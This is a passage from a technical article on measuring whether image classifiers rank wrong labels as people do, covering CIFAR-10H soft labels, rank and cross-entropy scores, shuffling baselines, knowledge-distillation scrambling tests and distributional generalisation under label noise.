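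The paper describes the measure in words, without a formula, so anyone who repeats it has to decide how to handle some cases. If everyone gave a picture the same label, there is no second choice to match, and leaving such pictures out reduces the set from 10,000 to about 6,400. Ties for second place need a rule, such as accepting either label. If a model mistakes a cat for a dog, giving "dog" 0.6 and "cat" 0.3, its second label is "cat" while people's is "dog", so it fails even though the model and people have the same top two labels. Removing the correct class from both lists first solves this, since "dog" then comes first in both.

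Scoring only the second choice may lose little information. Jeong and Chung (2023), in *Recovering Top-Two Answers and Confusion Probability in Multi-Choice Crowdsourcing*, examined six sets of crowdsourced answers and found that only the second most common answer was chosen nearly as often as the correct one. In one set of five-choice tasks, the top two answers made up 80% of all the votes. Their statistical model assumes that each task has one confusing wrong answer and that the other wrong answers are random guesses by careless workers. If CIFAR-10H is similar, the order from third place down is mostly noise. With 1,000 classes, scoring only the second choice would lose more, because a photograph of one breed of dog may resemble several other breeds.

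Peterson and colleagues used the measure to compare networks trained on human soft labels with those trained on single labels. They trained eight kinds of network on 9,000 of the CIFAR-10H pictures at a time and scored them on the other 1,000. Human soft labels raised second-best accuracy by about 5% on average. They also raised ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on the usual 50,000-picture CIFAR-10 training set, used here as a test set, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the most distant test set, in which zebras count as horses and ibexes as deer.

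In this experiment, a better order of the wrong labels accompanied better accuracy on unfamiliar pictures, but human soft labels change several things at once. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) argue in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* that earlier studies did not separate the benefit of soft labels from the correction of wrong labels. When most voters disagree with a dataset's label, the soft label also changes which answer the network is trained to treat as correct. In their tests on handwritten digits, which separated the two effects, human soft labels still improved accuracy, but the larger benefits were better calibration on difficult examples and more stable training.

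### Rank correlation over the wrong labels

Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete orders. When neither has ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of wrong labels and d is the difference between a label's position in the model's list and its position in the human one. For models A and C every d is 0, so ρ is +1. For B the differences are 3, 1, 1 and 3, their squares add up to 20, and with n = 4 the result is 1 − 120/60 = −1.

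Leaving the correct class in the list would inflate the agreement, as in the comparison of small and large teachers. For B, n would be 5 and ρ would rise from −1 to 0, the value expected for a random order.

Ties are a bigger difficulty. The usual remedy is to give tied labels the average of their positions and compute an ordinary correlation between the two lists of positions. But on many CIFAR-10H pictures, one wrong label has a few votes and the other eight have none. Even a model that puts the right label at the top then scores only 0.55, because it has put the other eight in some order and people have not. An average of 0.5 on such pictures would be nearly perfect. A better choice is to take only the pairs of wrong labels that received different numbers of votes and compute

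(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all such pairs)

This still runs from −1 to +1, and a model can reach +1 however many labels are tied.

Both versions give a swap at the bottom of the list the same weight as a swap at the top, though the order at the bottom is less reliable for both people and the model. Among the human votes, "deer" beat "frog" by 2 to 1, which is too few votes to show a real difference. Even the 7 to 2 result for "dog" over "deer" could be chance, since nine votes would split at least that unevenly about 18% of the time if people in general chose the two equally often.

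### Cross-entropy against human soft labels

Peterson and colleagues also scored the whole distribution, with the formula

cross-entropy = −(1/N) Σⱼ Σ_c pⱼ(c) ln qⱼ(c)

Here pⱼ(c) is the share of people who chose class c for picture j, qⱼ(c) is the model's probability for it, and N is the number of pictures. Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. On the cat picture, A scores 0.71 and B scores 1.23. A model that matched the votes exactly would get 0.66, the lowest possible score.

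Unlike second-best accuracy, this measure takes account of how many people chose each label, so a single stray vote has little effect. Its weakness is that it mixes order with confidence. Model C has the same order as A but scores 1.55, worse than B, because it leaves almost no probability for labels that a fifth of the people chose. The two parts can be separated:

cross-entropy = −[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)] + (1 − p) × (cross-entropy over the wrong labels)

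Here p is the share of votes for the correct class and q is the model's probability for it. The last term uses the wrong labels' votes and probabilities, each rescaled to sum to one. For A the formula gives 0.545 + 0.2 × 0.824, so less than a quarter of A's score comes from the wrong labels.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-best accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rank correlation, wrong labels only | +1 | −1 | +1 |
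| Cross-entropy, all labels | 0.71 | 1.23 | 1.55 |
| Cross-entropy, wrong labels only | 0.82 | 3.40 | 0.82 |

The version that covers only the wrong labels gives A and C the same score, as it should. But unweighted, a picture with one wrong vote would count as much as a picture with twenty, so each picture needs to be weighted by its number of wrong votes. The score also still depends on the temperature, which should be fitted for each model on separate pictures before any comparison.

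### Distance in a class hierarchy

Fifty votes per picture would be expensive for a dataset with 1,000 classes. A tree of classes costs nothing extra if one already exists. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, measured the distance between two classes as the height of their lowest common ancestor, the smallest group in the tree that contains both. Two breeds of terrier meet at a low branch, and a terrier and a lorry meet only near the root. This gives two scores:

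distance of a mistake = average height of the common ancestor of the true and the predicted class, over the errors

top-k distance = average height of the common ancestor of the true class and each of the k most probable classes, over all examples

The top-k distance includes labels further down the ranking and uses the pictures that the model classifies correctly. Scoring only the wrong labels requires first removing the true class from the list.

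An ordinarily trained network misclassified 31.58% of the pictures in a 608-class subset of ImageNet, and its mistakes had an average distance of 6.97 in a tree of height 13. Averaging over all the pictures, with right answers counted as zero, gives 0.3158 × 6.97 = 2.20, which mostly measures accuracy. The ImageNet competition stopped using a hierarchical score in 2012 because it ranked the entries in the same order as the plain error rates.

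The average distance of a model's mistakes can also mislead. Bertinetto and colleagues trained a network with a loss that penalised distant mistakes more heavily. The average distance fell to 6.58, but the error rate rose to 37.24%. The average would fall by the same amount if the network kept all its original mistakes and added new ones with an average distance of about 4.4. The top-20 distance is better evidence of a change in the order, and it also fell, from 7.05 to 6.14.

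Their comparison of well-known ImageNet networks calls for similar caution. Errors became much rarer over the years, but their average severity hardly changed. The stronger networks' remaining errors are on harder pictures, so the order of the wrong labels may have improved without changing that average.

### Agreement on errors beyond chance

Sometimes the only record is whether each answer was right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to test whether two models, or a model and a person, get the same pictures wrong:

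κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), with c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

c_obs is the share of pictures that both models get right or both get wrong, and a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies. Two models that are each 90% accurate would agree in this sense on 82% of the pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5.

Error consistency measures whether two models misclassify the same pictures. It does not measure how they rank the wrong labels. If one model labels a dog as a cat and the other labels it as a lorry, that counts as agreement. Models A and B also agree on the cat picture, since both are right.

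Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, changed the measure to use the probabilities. Their version, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, keeps the formula for κ but replaces both terms:

c_obs = average over examples of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

c_exp = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) × average of 1/(K − 1)

The sum runs over the K options of an example, and p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the two models' probabilities for option o. The terms m₁ and m₂ are the models' average probabilities for the correct option. c_obs is the probability that the models would give the same answer if each sampled one from its own distribution. The chance term assumes that independent models spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.

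This is a good way to compare two models, because it distinguishes between different mistakes and adjusts for accuracy. It is less suitable for judging the order of the wrong labels on easy pictures. If we treat the fifty people as the second model and use only the cat picture, A scores about 0.02 and B about −0.01. The signs are right, but the scores are close together because the measure multiplies probabilities, and those on the wrong labels are small. Even a model that matched the votes exactly would score only 0.03.

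### Baselines

These scores mean little unless we know what a model could get with less knowledge. The lowest baseline is a random order. With ten classes and the correct one removed, a random order ranks people's second choice first one time in nine, or 11%, and its rank correlation averages zero.

A second baseline ranks the wrong labels by how common they are in the training data. CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in each class, so this baseline does no better there than a random order. In a collection of wildlife photographs, mostly of deer, a network could put "deer" second for almost every picture and often be right. A variant ranks the labels by how often people choose each one by mistake across the whole dataset.

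The most useful baseline shuffles the wrong-answer probabilities among pictures of the same class. It separates what the model knows about cats in general from what it knows about a particular cat:

1. Group the held-out pictures by their correct class.
2. For each picture, set aside the probability of the correct class and rescale the rest to sum to one.
3. Deal these rescaled lists out again at random within the group, and leave the human votes and the probability of the correct class where they were.
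4. Compute the score, repeat a few hundred times and take the average.

If people confuse one picture of a cat with a dog and another with a deer, a model that puts "dog" second for the first picture and "deer" second for the other has a second-best accuracy of 100%. When the model's lists are shuffled at random between the two pictures, they end up in the right places half the time, so the average accuracy falls to 50%. A model that always puts "dog" second scores 50% before and after shuffling. It has learned something about cats, but its order contains no information about these particular cats. Shuffling soft labels during training is a different experiment, which tests what a student model learns from them.

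Tree distance depends only on the true class and the labels in the model's top-k list, so shuffling these lists among examples of the same class doesn't change the average distance. A class hierarchy can therefore test only what the model has learned about classes, not about individual examples.

Human votes do contain information about individual pictures, and networks can learn it. Peterson and colleagues trained networks further with the usual single labels, with the average human soft label of each class, or with each picture's own soft label. For a network called PyramidNet, cross-entropy on held-out pictures was 0.51 with single labels, 0.36 with class averages and 0.28 with the pictures' own labels. For VGG, an older design, the figures were 0.54, 0.42 and 0.34. Class averages brought more than half of the improvement. The rest may have less to do with the order of the wrong labels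 than it seems, because a picture's own votes also show whether it is ambiguous, while a class average is equally soft for every picture in the class.

### Putting an interval on the score

The simplest method is the bootstrap. It draws pictures from the test set with replacement until it has as many as the set contains, computes the score on them, repeats this a thousand times or more, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores. A comparison of two models should score both on the same draws and report the interval for the difference between their scores. Near-duplicate pictures should be drawn as a group, since they aren't independent evidence.

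The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of pictures scored. With a second-best accuracy of 60% on the 6,435 CIFAR-10H pictures that people labelled differently, the interval is about 1.2 percentage points either way. For a network with 95% accuracy, scoring only its roughly 500 errors widens the interval to about 4.3 points either way.

This interval treats the votes as fixed. Resampling each picture's recorded votes shows how much the score depends on who took part. The interval also describes only one trained network. A claim about a training method requires several networks trained from different starting weights, because two runs can reach the same accuracy but order the wrong labels differently.

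Geirhos and colleagues recommend using simulation to find the range of error consistency (κ) expected by chance, partly because a formula many publications still use for this interval is wrong. They simulated pairs of unrelated observers 100,000 times and recorded the range of κ. The range is wide for small tests. With 160 pictures and accuracies of 0.75 and 0.54 (the averages for people and networks in one of their experiments), chance alone gives values between about −0.14 and 0.14.

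### How recent vision models score

We know more from recent studies about how uncertain vision models are than about how they order the wrong labels. Singh and Pakrashi trained eight networks further on CIFAR-10 and compared the entropy of their outputs with the entropy of the human votes. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread over the labels. The rank correlation was weak, between 0.24 and 0.35. It was higher, between 0.41 and 0.55, on photographs of facial expressions, where people disagree much more. All eight networks chose the same label on 78% of the CIFAR-10 pictures that divided the voters.

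The 78% probably overstates how much the networks differ from people, since one dissenting vote out of 51 was enough to count a picture as divided. The correlations are a fairer summary, but entropy doesn't depend on which label has which probability. Models A and B have exactly the same entropy, so a network could do well on this test even if it ranked the wrong labels in reverse order.

Ordinary networks score much better on cross-entropy once their confidence is corrected. In 2019, Peterson and colleagues reported scores of 0.54 for PyramidNet, 0.71 for VGG and 0.82 for a ResNet before any further training. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) reports 0.296 for a ResNet-50 and 0.277 for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, using the temperature that best fits the human votes. A more flexible correction, which can also change the order of the labels, reduced these to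 0.271 and 0.255. The two studies used different networks, so the comparison is rough, but overconfidence probably caused much of the early gap between networks and people.

The remaining gap is harder to judge. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) give a human ceiling of 0.55 nats, based on the cross-entropy between separate groups of people. Networks already score about half that, so it can't be a real limit. Small groups of voters leave many labels with no votes, and the penalty for this may explain the high figure. Singh and Pakrashi report an average vote entropy equivalent to about 0.17 nats, the lowest score any model could get on the full set.

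Chang Ortega and colleagues also tested whether the training objective matters. They trained eleven networks of the same design on different mixtures of two objectives, predicting the label and modelling the pictures themselves. Cross-entropy with the human votes was lowest when modelling the pictures had a weight of 0.8 out of 1. None of the networks had seen human soft labels, so training on those labels can't explain the improvement. It might come from a better ordering of the wrong labels or from lower confidence, and a score over only the wrong labels would help to tell which.

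### Are human confusions the right standard?

The main objection to these scores is that neither people's confusions nor a class hierarchy is a definitive measure of which classes are alike. A dolphin is closer to a bat than to a shark in a biological tree, but "shark" is a reasonable second choice for a network that is given only photographs. Human votes depend on eyesight, habit and the size of the picture. A network could rely on features that people ignore, work well on new pictures and still score badly.

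There is evidence that networks rely on different features from people. Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks pictures of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Error consistency averaged 0.331 between two people. It was 0.068 between a person and a ResNet-50, and 0.711 between the ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. The two networks tended to misclassify the same pictures, and these were mostly not the ones that people misclassified.

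Accuracy doesn't require a sensible order either. When Bertinetto and colleagues trained networks with a randomly scrambled tree of species, some of these networks made fewer errors than those trained with the real tree. But networks learned the scrambled tree much less well than the real one, apparently because related species share visible features. A taxonomy is therefore an imperfect but not arbitrary standard for ordering picture labels.

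The objection is right about low scores. A low score is evidence against the similarity reading of the claim but not against the generalisation reading, so it is not evidence of memorisation.

High scores are more informative, because a network trained on single labels has never seen the human votes for the held-out pictures. If its order matches those votes better than the shuffled lists do, it must have picked up something in the individual pictures that people also respond to. A high score that shuffling doesn't reduce is weaker evidence, because the network could have learned that cats resemble dogs from training pictures of cats labelled "dog".

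A second network can help interpret a low score. The researcher splits the training data in half, keeping near-duplicates in the same half, and trains a network on each half from different starting weights. The researcher then compares the two networks' orders on the same held-out pictures, again with shuffling within classes. If both networks put "airplane" second for birds against a blue sky but not for birds in a tree, the order comes from something present in both halves, even if no human voter would choose "airplane". If the two orders agree no better than shuffled ones, each network's differences from the class average are probably accidents of its own training.

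## Testing whether the order of the wrong answers matters

The order in which a network ranks the wrong labels can match human votes, or a second network's order, without being useful. Researchers test whether it is useful by removing the order from a teacher's soft labels and measuring how much worse a student trained on them performs.

### Scrambling the soft labels

Suppose a teacher gives a photograph of a dog the probabilities 0.90 for "dog", 0.07 for "cat", 0.02 for "deer" and 0.01 for "lorry". Scrambling keeps the 0.90 and deals out the other numbers at random, so "lorry" might get 0.07 and "cat" 0.01. The label is as soft as before and the confidence in "dog" is the same, but nothing in it now indicates which classes resemble this dog. The full test has four steps:

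1. Train a teacher and save its probabilities for every picture that the students will train on.
2. Scramble all the probabilities except the highest, separately for each picture.
3. Train students on the original soft labels, on the scrambled ones and on ordinary labels, with the same network design and settings. Repeat this with several sets of starting weights.
4. Compare the test errors:

share of the gain that survives = (error with ordinary labels − error with scrambled labels) / (error with ordinary labels − error with original soft labels)

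If the share is close to 100%, the order was not the source of the gain. A low share is harder to interpret, because scrambling adds noise as well as removing information. For example, a scrambled label that implies a dog is similar to a lorry may itself harm training.

### Born-again networks

Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, ran this test on students with the same design and size as their teachers. The networks were DenseNets, in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers, and the task was CIFAR-100. Each student trained only on its teacher's probabilities, at temperature 1. The teacher had trained on ordinary labels, so its error served as the baseline.

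Furlanello and colleagues also trained students on ordinary labels, without any wrong-answer probabilities, but weighted each picture in proportion to the teacher's highest probability for it. The table gives the test errors in per cent, and the last column is calculated with the formula above.

| Network | Teacher | Normal student | Scrambled wrong answers | Confidence weights only | Gain that survives scrambling |
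|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 | 32% |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.43 | 17.42 | 26% |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.84 | 17.16 | 40% |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.34 | 17.12 | 61% |

For DenseNet-112-33, the normal student improved on its teacher by 1.30 points and the scrambled one by 0.41. Across all four networks, the scrambled students kept 38% of the normal students' gain. Students trained with confidence weights got only 11% of it. One of them gained nothing, and the largest did worse than its teacher.

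These shares are rough. The test set has 10,000 pictures, so 0.41 points is 41 pictures. Furlanello and colleagues also trained a second normal student for each network, changing only the random seed. For DenseNet-112-33, this student had an error of 17.61%, and using it in the comparison would double the surviving share to 64%. For the other three networks, the two normal students were within 0.13 points of each other. The scrambled student did worse than both normal students in all four cases, so the order probably helped, but how much is uncertain.

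*Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation* (Gu, Wu and Tresp, 2020) repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with small networks and five runs of each. A student with eight convolutional layers reached 86.86% accuracy with ordinary labels, 88.48% with soft labels and 87.73% with scrambled soft labels, so the scrambled labels gave 54% of the gain from soft labels. For a student with six layers, they gave 82% of the gain.

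### How a teacher's confidence can help

Part of the gain can survive because soft labels change how strongly each picture affects the student. With cross-entropy at temperature 1, the gradient for a class's logit is the student's probability for that class minus the target. Let q be the student's probability for the correct class and p the teacher's. An ordinary label gives a gradient of q − 1 and a soft label gives q − p, so

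gradient with soft label / gradient with ordinary label = (p − q) / (1 − q)

If the student gives the correct class 0.6, the ratio is 0.875 when the teacher gives it 0.95, but only 0.25 when the teacher gives it 0.7. Pictures that the teacher finds hard therefore have less influence, which could help if many of them are blurred, ambiguous or mislabelled. The order of the wrong answers doesn't affect this weighting. The gradients over all the classes sum to zero, so the student's and teacher's probabilities for the correct class also fix the total gradient for the wrong classes, and the order only determines how that total is divided among them.

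Tang, Shivanna and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation*, showed that this rescaling is the main effect of distillation when there are only two classes, since a single wrong answer has no order. They also corrected the weights used by Furlanello and colleagues, which were based on the teacher's highest probability. That probability is also large when the teacher is confidently wrong, so the weights should depend on its probability for the correct class instead. The correction probably made little difference on CIFAR-100, where the teachers classified almost every training picture correctly.

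A bigger limitation is that the weights do nothing to stop overconfidence. If the student's probability for the correct class is 0.8 and the teacher's is 0.7, the soft label pushes the correct logit down, while a weighted ordinary label still pushes it up, only less strongly.

Gu and colleagues tested the weights by randomly shuffling them among the pictures in each training batch. The eight-layer student reached 87.41% with the shuffled weights and 87.03% with the real ones, while the six-layer student reached 85.74% and 85.65%. They concluded that the teacher's confidence is not a useful part of distillation. The experiment supports this for confidence used as a weight, but it doesn't test confidence used as a target.

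### Regularisation or class similarity

Regularisation is any change to training that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. One explanation of distillation is that soft labels act mainly as a regulariser, and the other is that they convey which classes are similar. Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, argued that regularisation is at least as important. At temperature 1, distillation is label smoothing with the teacher's probabilities in place of equal ones:

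target = (1 − α) × ordinary label + α × teacher's probabilities

They tested the argument with a very poor teacher, a network that had trained on CIFAR-100 for one epoch and was right 15.48% of the time. A small student, MobileNetV2, still gained 2.27 points from it, compared with 2.67 points from the same teacher after full training. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the poor teacher had learned something (guessing would be right 1% of the time). A network may well learn to tell animals from vehicles before it can tell one animal from another.

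Their hand-made teacher is a better test, because it contains no information about which classes are similar. It gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally among the wrong classes. At temperature 20 with 100 classes, this becomes about 1.6% for the correct class and 0.99% for each of the others. MobileNetV2 gained 2.50 points from this teacher, almost as much as from the real one, while ordinary label smoothing gave it 0.94 points. Another small network, ShuffleNetV2, gained 1.75 points from the hand-made teacher and 1.71 from the real one. So a regulariser that doesn't rank the wrong answers can match a real teacher, and comparing a real teacher only with mild label smoothing can make the order seem more important than it is.

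Tang and colleagues tried to separate the effects by building soft labels that each kept part of the teacher's information. They trained a 20-layer student with a 56-layer teacher on CIFAR-100, and a 50-layer student with a 152-layer teacher on ImageNet. The table gives the students' accuracy in per cent, averaged over four runs.

| Information in the labels | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
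| Ordinary labels | 72.51 | 76.34 |
| Label smoothing | 73.87 | 76.83 |
| Teacher's confidence for each picture, wrong answers equal | 75.08 | 77.00 |
| Class similarities, the same for every picture in a class | 74.30 | 76.95 |
| Confidence and class similarities combined | 75.24 | 77.17 |
| All the teacher's probabilities | 75.94 | 77.49 |
| The teacher's highest probabilities, the rest made equal | 76.17 | 77.85 |

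Keeping the teacher's confidence but giving every wrong answer the same probability preserved 75% of the gain on CIFAR-100 and 57% on ImageNet. This is a cleaner test than scrambling the probabilities, because it removes the order without adding false similarities. If every pass through the data used a new random scramble, though, the loss would average out to the loss with equal probabilities.

The effects overlap, so the remaining 25% and 43% can't simply be attributed to the order of the wrong answers. Class similarities without the teacher's confidence gave 52% and 53% of the gain, which brings the shares to more than 100%. Part of that 52% and 53% comes from soft labels alone, since label smoothing gave 40% and 43%.

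Whether the order helps also depends on how similar the classes are. Tang and colleagues made an artificial dataset with 50 classes in ten groups and varied the similarity within each group. When the classes were unrelated, students reached 57.05% accuracy if they were trained on the teacher's confidence in the right answer with equal probabilities for the wrong ones, and 55.97% if they were trained on all the teacher's probabilities. When the classes in a group were fairly similar, training on all the probabilities did better, with 57.70% against 56.25%.

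Tang and colleagues found that training the teacher with label smoothing also hurt students that never received its information about which classes are similar. Müller and colleagues had attributed the poor results of such teachers to the loss of this information. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 76.00% to 75.02% for students that used all the teacher's probabilities, and from 74.81% to 74.13% for students that used only its confidence. Label smoothing had made the teacher's confidence more uniform across pictures, so that confidence was less useful for telling easy pictures from hard ones.

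More recent studies reach different conclusions about regularisation, partly because they used different amounts of data and different controls. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained teachers on all of CIFAR-100 and students on part of it. With a tenth of the data, students reached 35.36% accuracy with ordinary labels. Label smoothing added 0.38 points and distillation added 25.46. With all the data, label smoothing added 0.47 points and distillation added 2.12.

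Label smoothing cannot account for a gain of 25 points. But this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the order, because the teacher was trained on ten times as much data as the student and its confidence in each picture reflected that. Training a student on a tenth of the data with scrambled soft labels would show how much of the gain depends on the order.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal ones for all classes, including the correct one, and tried three weights for this target. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, students reached 64.0% accuracy without a teacher, at best 64.4% with the real one and at best 65.7% with equal probabilities. These figures come from the runs where the teacher had trained on randomly altered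 pictures. The heaviest weight on equal probabilities reduced accuracy to 40.0%. Equal probabilities also did better on short recordings of spoken words, with 89.2% against 88.7%.

On the full ImageNet, a small student reached 68.0% without a teacher, 68.4% with equal probabilities for the wrong answers, and 70.3% with the real teacher. The real teacher also gave better results on a small language task. All these experiments used temperature 1, which puts real teachers at a disadvantage when they have fitted their training data closely. On TinyImageNet without altered pictures, the teacher's average training loss was 0.0014, so its soft labels were almost the same as ordinary labels.

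*A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a review, concludes that regularisation and class similarity both contribute to the gain from distillation. This fits the evidence better than either explanation alone. When image classifiers train on plenty of data, much of the gain seems to come from softness and confidence, and the order of the wrong answers adds more, especially when there are many related classes.

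### Confusion distillation

Scrambling destroys both class-level information, such as that dogs resemble cats, and example-level information about one particular dog. A student might gain from either.

For class-level information, *What Do Students Learn?* measured how similar a large teacher's average probabilities on CIFAR-100 were to the confusion table of an 18-layer network trained without a teacher. A confusion table records how often a network assigns pictures of one class to each of the others. With the correct class removed, the correlation between the two tables was 0.85, and the average cosine similarity between matching rows was 0.76, where 1 means identical proportions. A stricter measure of overlap gave only 0.38, but it also falls when the rows' totals differ, so two rows with the same proportions would score only 0.5 if one total were twice the other.

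The study then uses the confusion table in place of a teacher, a method it calls confusion distillation:

1. Train the network on ordinary labels for a while.
2. Record its confusion table after each epoch and keep a running average, which starts from label smoothing and gives the newest table a weight of 0.1.
3. Use the row for each class as the soft label for every picture in that class, together with the ordinary label.
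4. Return to ordinary labels, and alternate between the two kinds of training.

The alternation matters because long periods on the confusion table lowered accuracy. With one such schedule, the 18-layer network's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 66.3%. According to the study, this happens because the network reinforces its own bad confusions, such as birds with cars.

The best schedules improved accuracy, but part of the improvement may come from longer training. The networks without confusion distillation trained for 200 epochs, while the best results with it took 300. When both trained for 200 epochs, confusion distillation changed accuracy by +0.99, +0.26, +0.15 and −0.32 points for the four networks. The study also has no control with a scrambled confusion table, so the 0.99-point gain might come from the softness of the targets rather than the order of the wrong answers.

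The similarity between the tables is therefore better evidence than the accuracy gains. It suggests that much of the class-level order in a teacher's output also appears in a smaller network's mistakes, so it does not reflect anything special the teacher has learned. A confusion table cannot contain information about individual pictures, because it gives every picture in a class the same soft label.

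Some evidence suggests that information about individual examples helps too. Tang and colleagues got 80% of the full gain on CIFAR-100 and 72% on ImageNet by combining the teacher's confidence with fixed class similarities. The rest may come from differences between pictures of the same class. But they derived the class similarities from the weights of the teacher's last layer, and a better estimate might have recovered more of the gain.

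A more direct test would train another group of students on soft labels shuffled within each class, as in the scoring baselines. If these students do worse than students trained on the original soft labels, the difference comes from example-level information. If they do better than students trained on completely scrambled labels, class-level information helps as well.

Other tests measure how far down the ranking the useful information extends. Tang and colleagues kept the teacher's 25 highest probabilities on CIFAR-100 and made the other 75 equal, which gave slightly better results than the full list. They tuned the settings separately for each method, so the small advantage may not mean much, but losing the order of the bottom 75 classes evidently did no harm. *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation* (2024) describes a finer test, which swaps the probability at one position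 in the ranking with the probability at the last position and measures the change in the student's accuracy. If the last position contains nothing useful, repeating this for each position shows which ones the student uses.

### Useful order and generalised knowledge

If students do worse when only the order has changed, the order was useful to them. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with human votes, because the experimenter changed the order and observed the effect. It still doesn't show that the order reflects what the teacher generalised.

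The soft labels usually come from the teacher's own training pictures, and it may rank the wrong answers differently on new pictures. The students are tested on held-out pictures, but their accuracy measures what they learned, and the experiment doesn't use the teacher's ranking on those pictures.

Students can also pick up a teacher's mistakes. In the TinyImageNet runs with altered pictures, Mason-Williams and colleagues found that distillation increased agreement with the teacher by about 12 points on pictures the teacher got wrong, much more than on pictures it got right. Some of this difference is expected, because networks that are both right already agree, which leaves less room for agreement to increase. The shared mistakes could come from a general pattern, such as blue sky behind birds, or from something peculiar to that teacher.

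These students also matched the teacher's ranking of the classes more closely than independently trained networks did, yet they were less accurate than students trained with equal probabilities. So a student can learn the order without becoming more accurate. If scrambling makes no difference to accuracy, the order may still contain information that the student could have learned from ordinary labels, or that doesn't improve its test score. The students' own wrong answers on held-out pictures are therefore worth scoring as well as their accuracy.

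A researcher can bring the test closer to the original claim by setting aside a large group of pictures before training the teacher, and training the students only on the teacher's soft labels for those pictures. The students then learn from the teacher's order of wrong answers on pictures it has never seen. If scrambling that order made the students worse, that would show the order is useful, but memorisation could still be part of the reason, because students can recover labels that a teacher has memorised even when those labels follow no pattern.

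## When held-out errors copy noise in the training labels

A network's errors on a picture it never saw may still come from wrong labels in the training set, even though it cannot have memorised that picture's label. If annotators labelled some of the cats in the training set as lorries, the network may call a similar share of new cats lorries. Its errors then follow an orderly pattern unrelated to what cats and lorries look like.

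### The flipped-cats experiment

Nakkiran and Bansal gave the best-known demonstration in *Distributional Generalization* (2020). They relabelled the CIFAR-10 pictures as "animal" or "object", then changed each training cat's label to "object" with a probability of 30%. Cats make up a tenth of the pictures, so only 3% of the training labels were wrong. They trained a WideResNet, a standard image network, until it fitted every training label, including the wrong ones.

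The network called roughly 30% of the test cats objects and left the other animals largely unaffected, even though the training labels did not distinguish cats from other animals. It might have ignored the rare labelling mistakes, or spread a few errors over all the animals. A network that minimised its errors would have called every cat an animal, because 70% of the training cats had that label.

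Nakkiran and Bansal got similar results with all ten classes. When they changed a share p of the airplane labels to "automobile", the network classified close to the same share of test airplanes as automobiles, for values of p from 0 to 1. In another test, they picked two other classes at random for each class, then changed each label to the first with 30% probability and to the second with 20% probability. The network's test errors closely matched these changes. Because the target classes were random, similarity between classes cannot explain this pattern.

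A year earlier, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, had claimed much the same: a network assigns new pictures of class i to class j as often as the training set does. They used this to predict accuracy on held-out pictures whose labels contain the same noise. If a share ε of each class has one particular wrong label, the network's answer matches the given label when both are right or both are flipped:

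accuracy against noisy labels = (1 − ε)² + ε²

At ε = 0.4 this is 52%, although the network's answer is the true class for 60% of the pictures.

### Distributional generalisation

In the ordinary sense, a model generalises if its error rate is about the same on training and test pictures. Distributional generalisation extends this to other properties of the answers. Let g be a function that takes a picture x and the model's answer f(x) and returns a number between 0 and 1. The model generalises distributionally, with respect to a chosen family of such functions, if every g in the family satisfies

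average of g(x, f(x)) over training pictures ≈ average of g(x, f(x)) over test pictures

If g is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is ordinary generalisation. If g is 1 when the picture shows a cat and the answer is "object", and 0 otherwise, this is the flipped-cats result, and g averages about 3% on both sides.

The property cannot hold for every g. A network with no training errors and many test errors fails it for the error rate itself. Nakkiran and Bansal therefore proposed a narrower conjecture for networks that fit all their training labels. Let L be a way of sorting pictures into groups, such as the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Suppose that the same kind of network, trained on the same number of pictures with the groups as labels, would put new pictures in the wrong group at most a share ε of the time. The conjecture is then

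(L(x), f(x)) ≈ (L(x), y), to within ε

The left side is the joint distribution of a test picture's group and the network's answer. The right side is the joint distribution of a picture's group and its label y, where y is as noisy as in training. "To within ε" means that the two distributions' probabilities for any combination of outcomes differ by at most ε.

A WideResNet misclassifies about 4% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, so the tolerance ε is about 0.04 for the ten classes. Since the flipped cats are only 3% of the pictures, a network that ignored the flips completely would also satisfy the conjecture for that grouping. The experiment with random target classes is a much stricter test because half of all the labels were wrong.

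The effect can also occur when the labels are correct. AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, gets only 56.5% of test pictures right and often labels the wrong dogs as terriers. But it labels 20.9% of dogs as terriers, which is close to the true proportion of 22.4%.

### Why nearest neighbours behave this way

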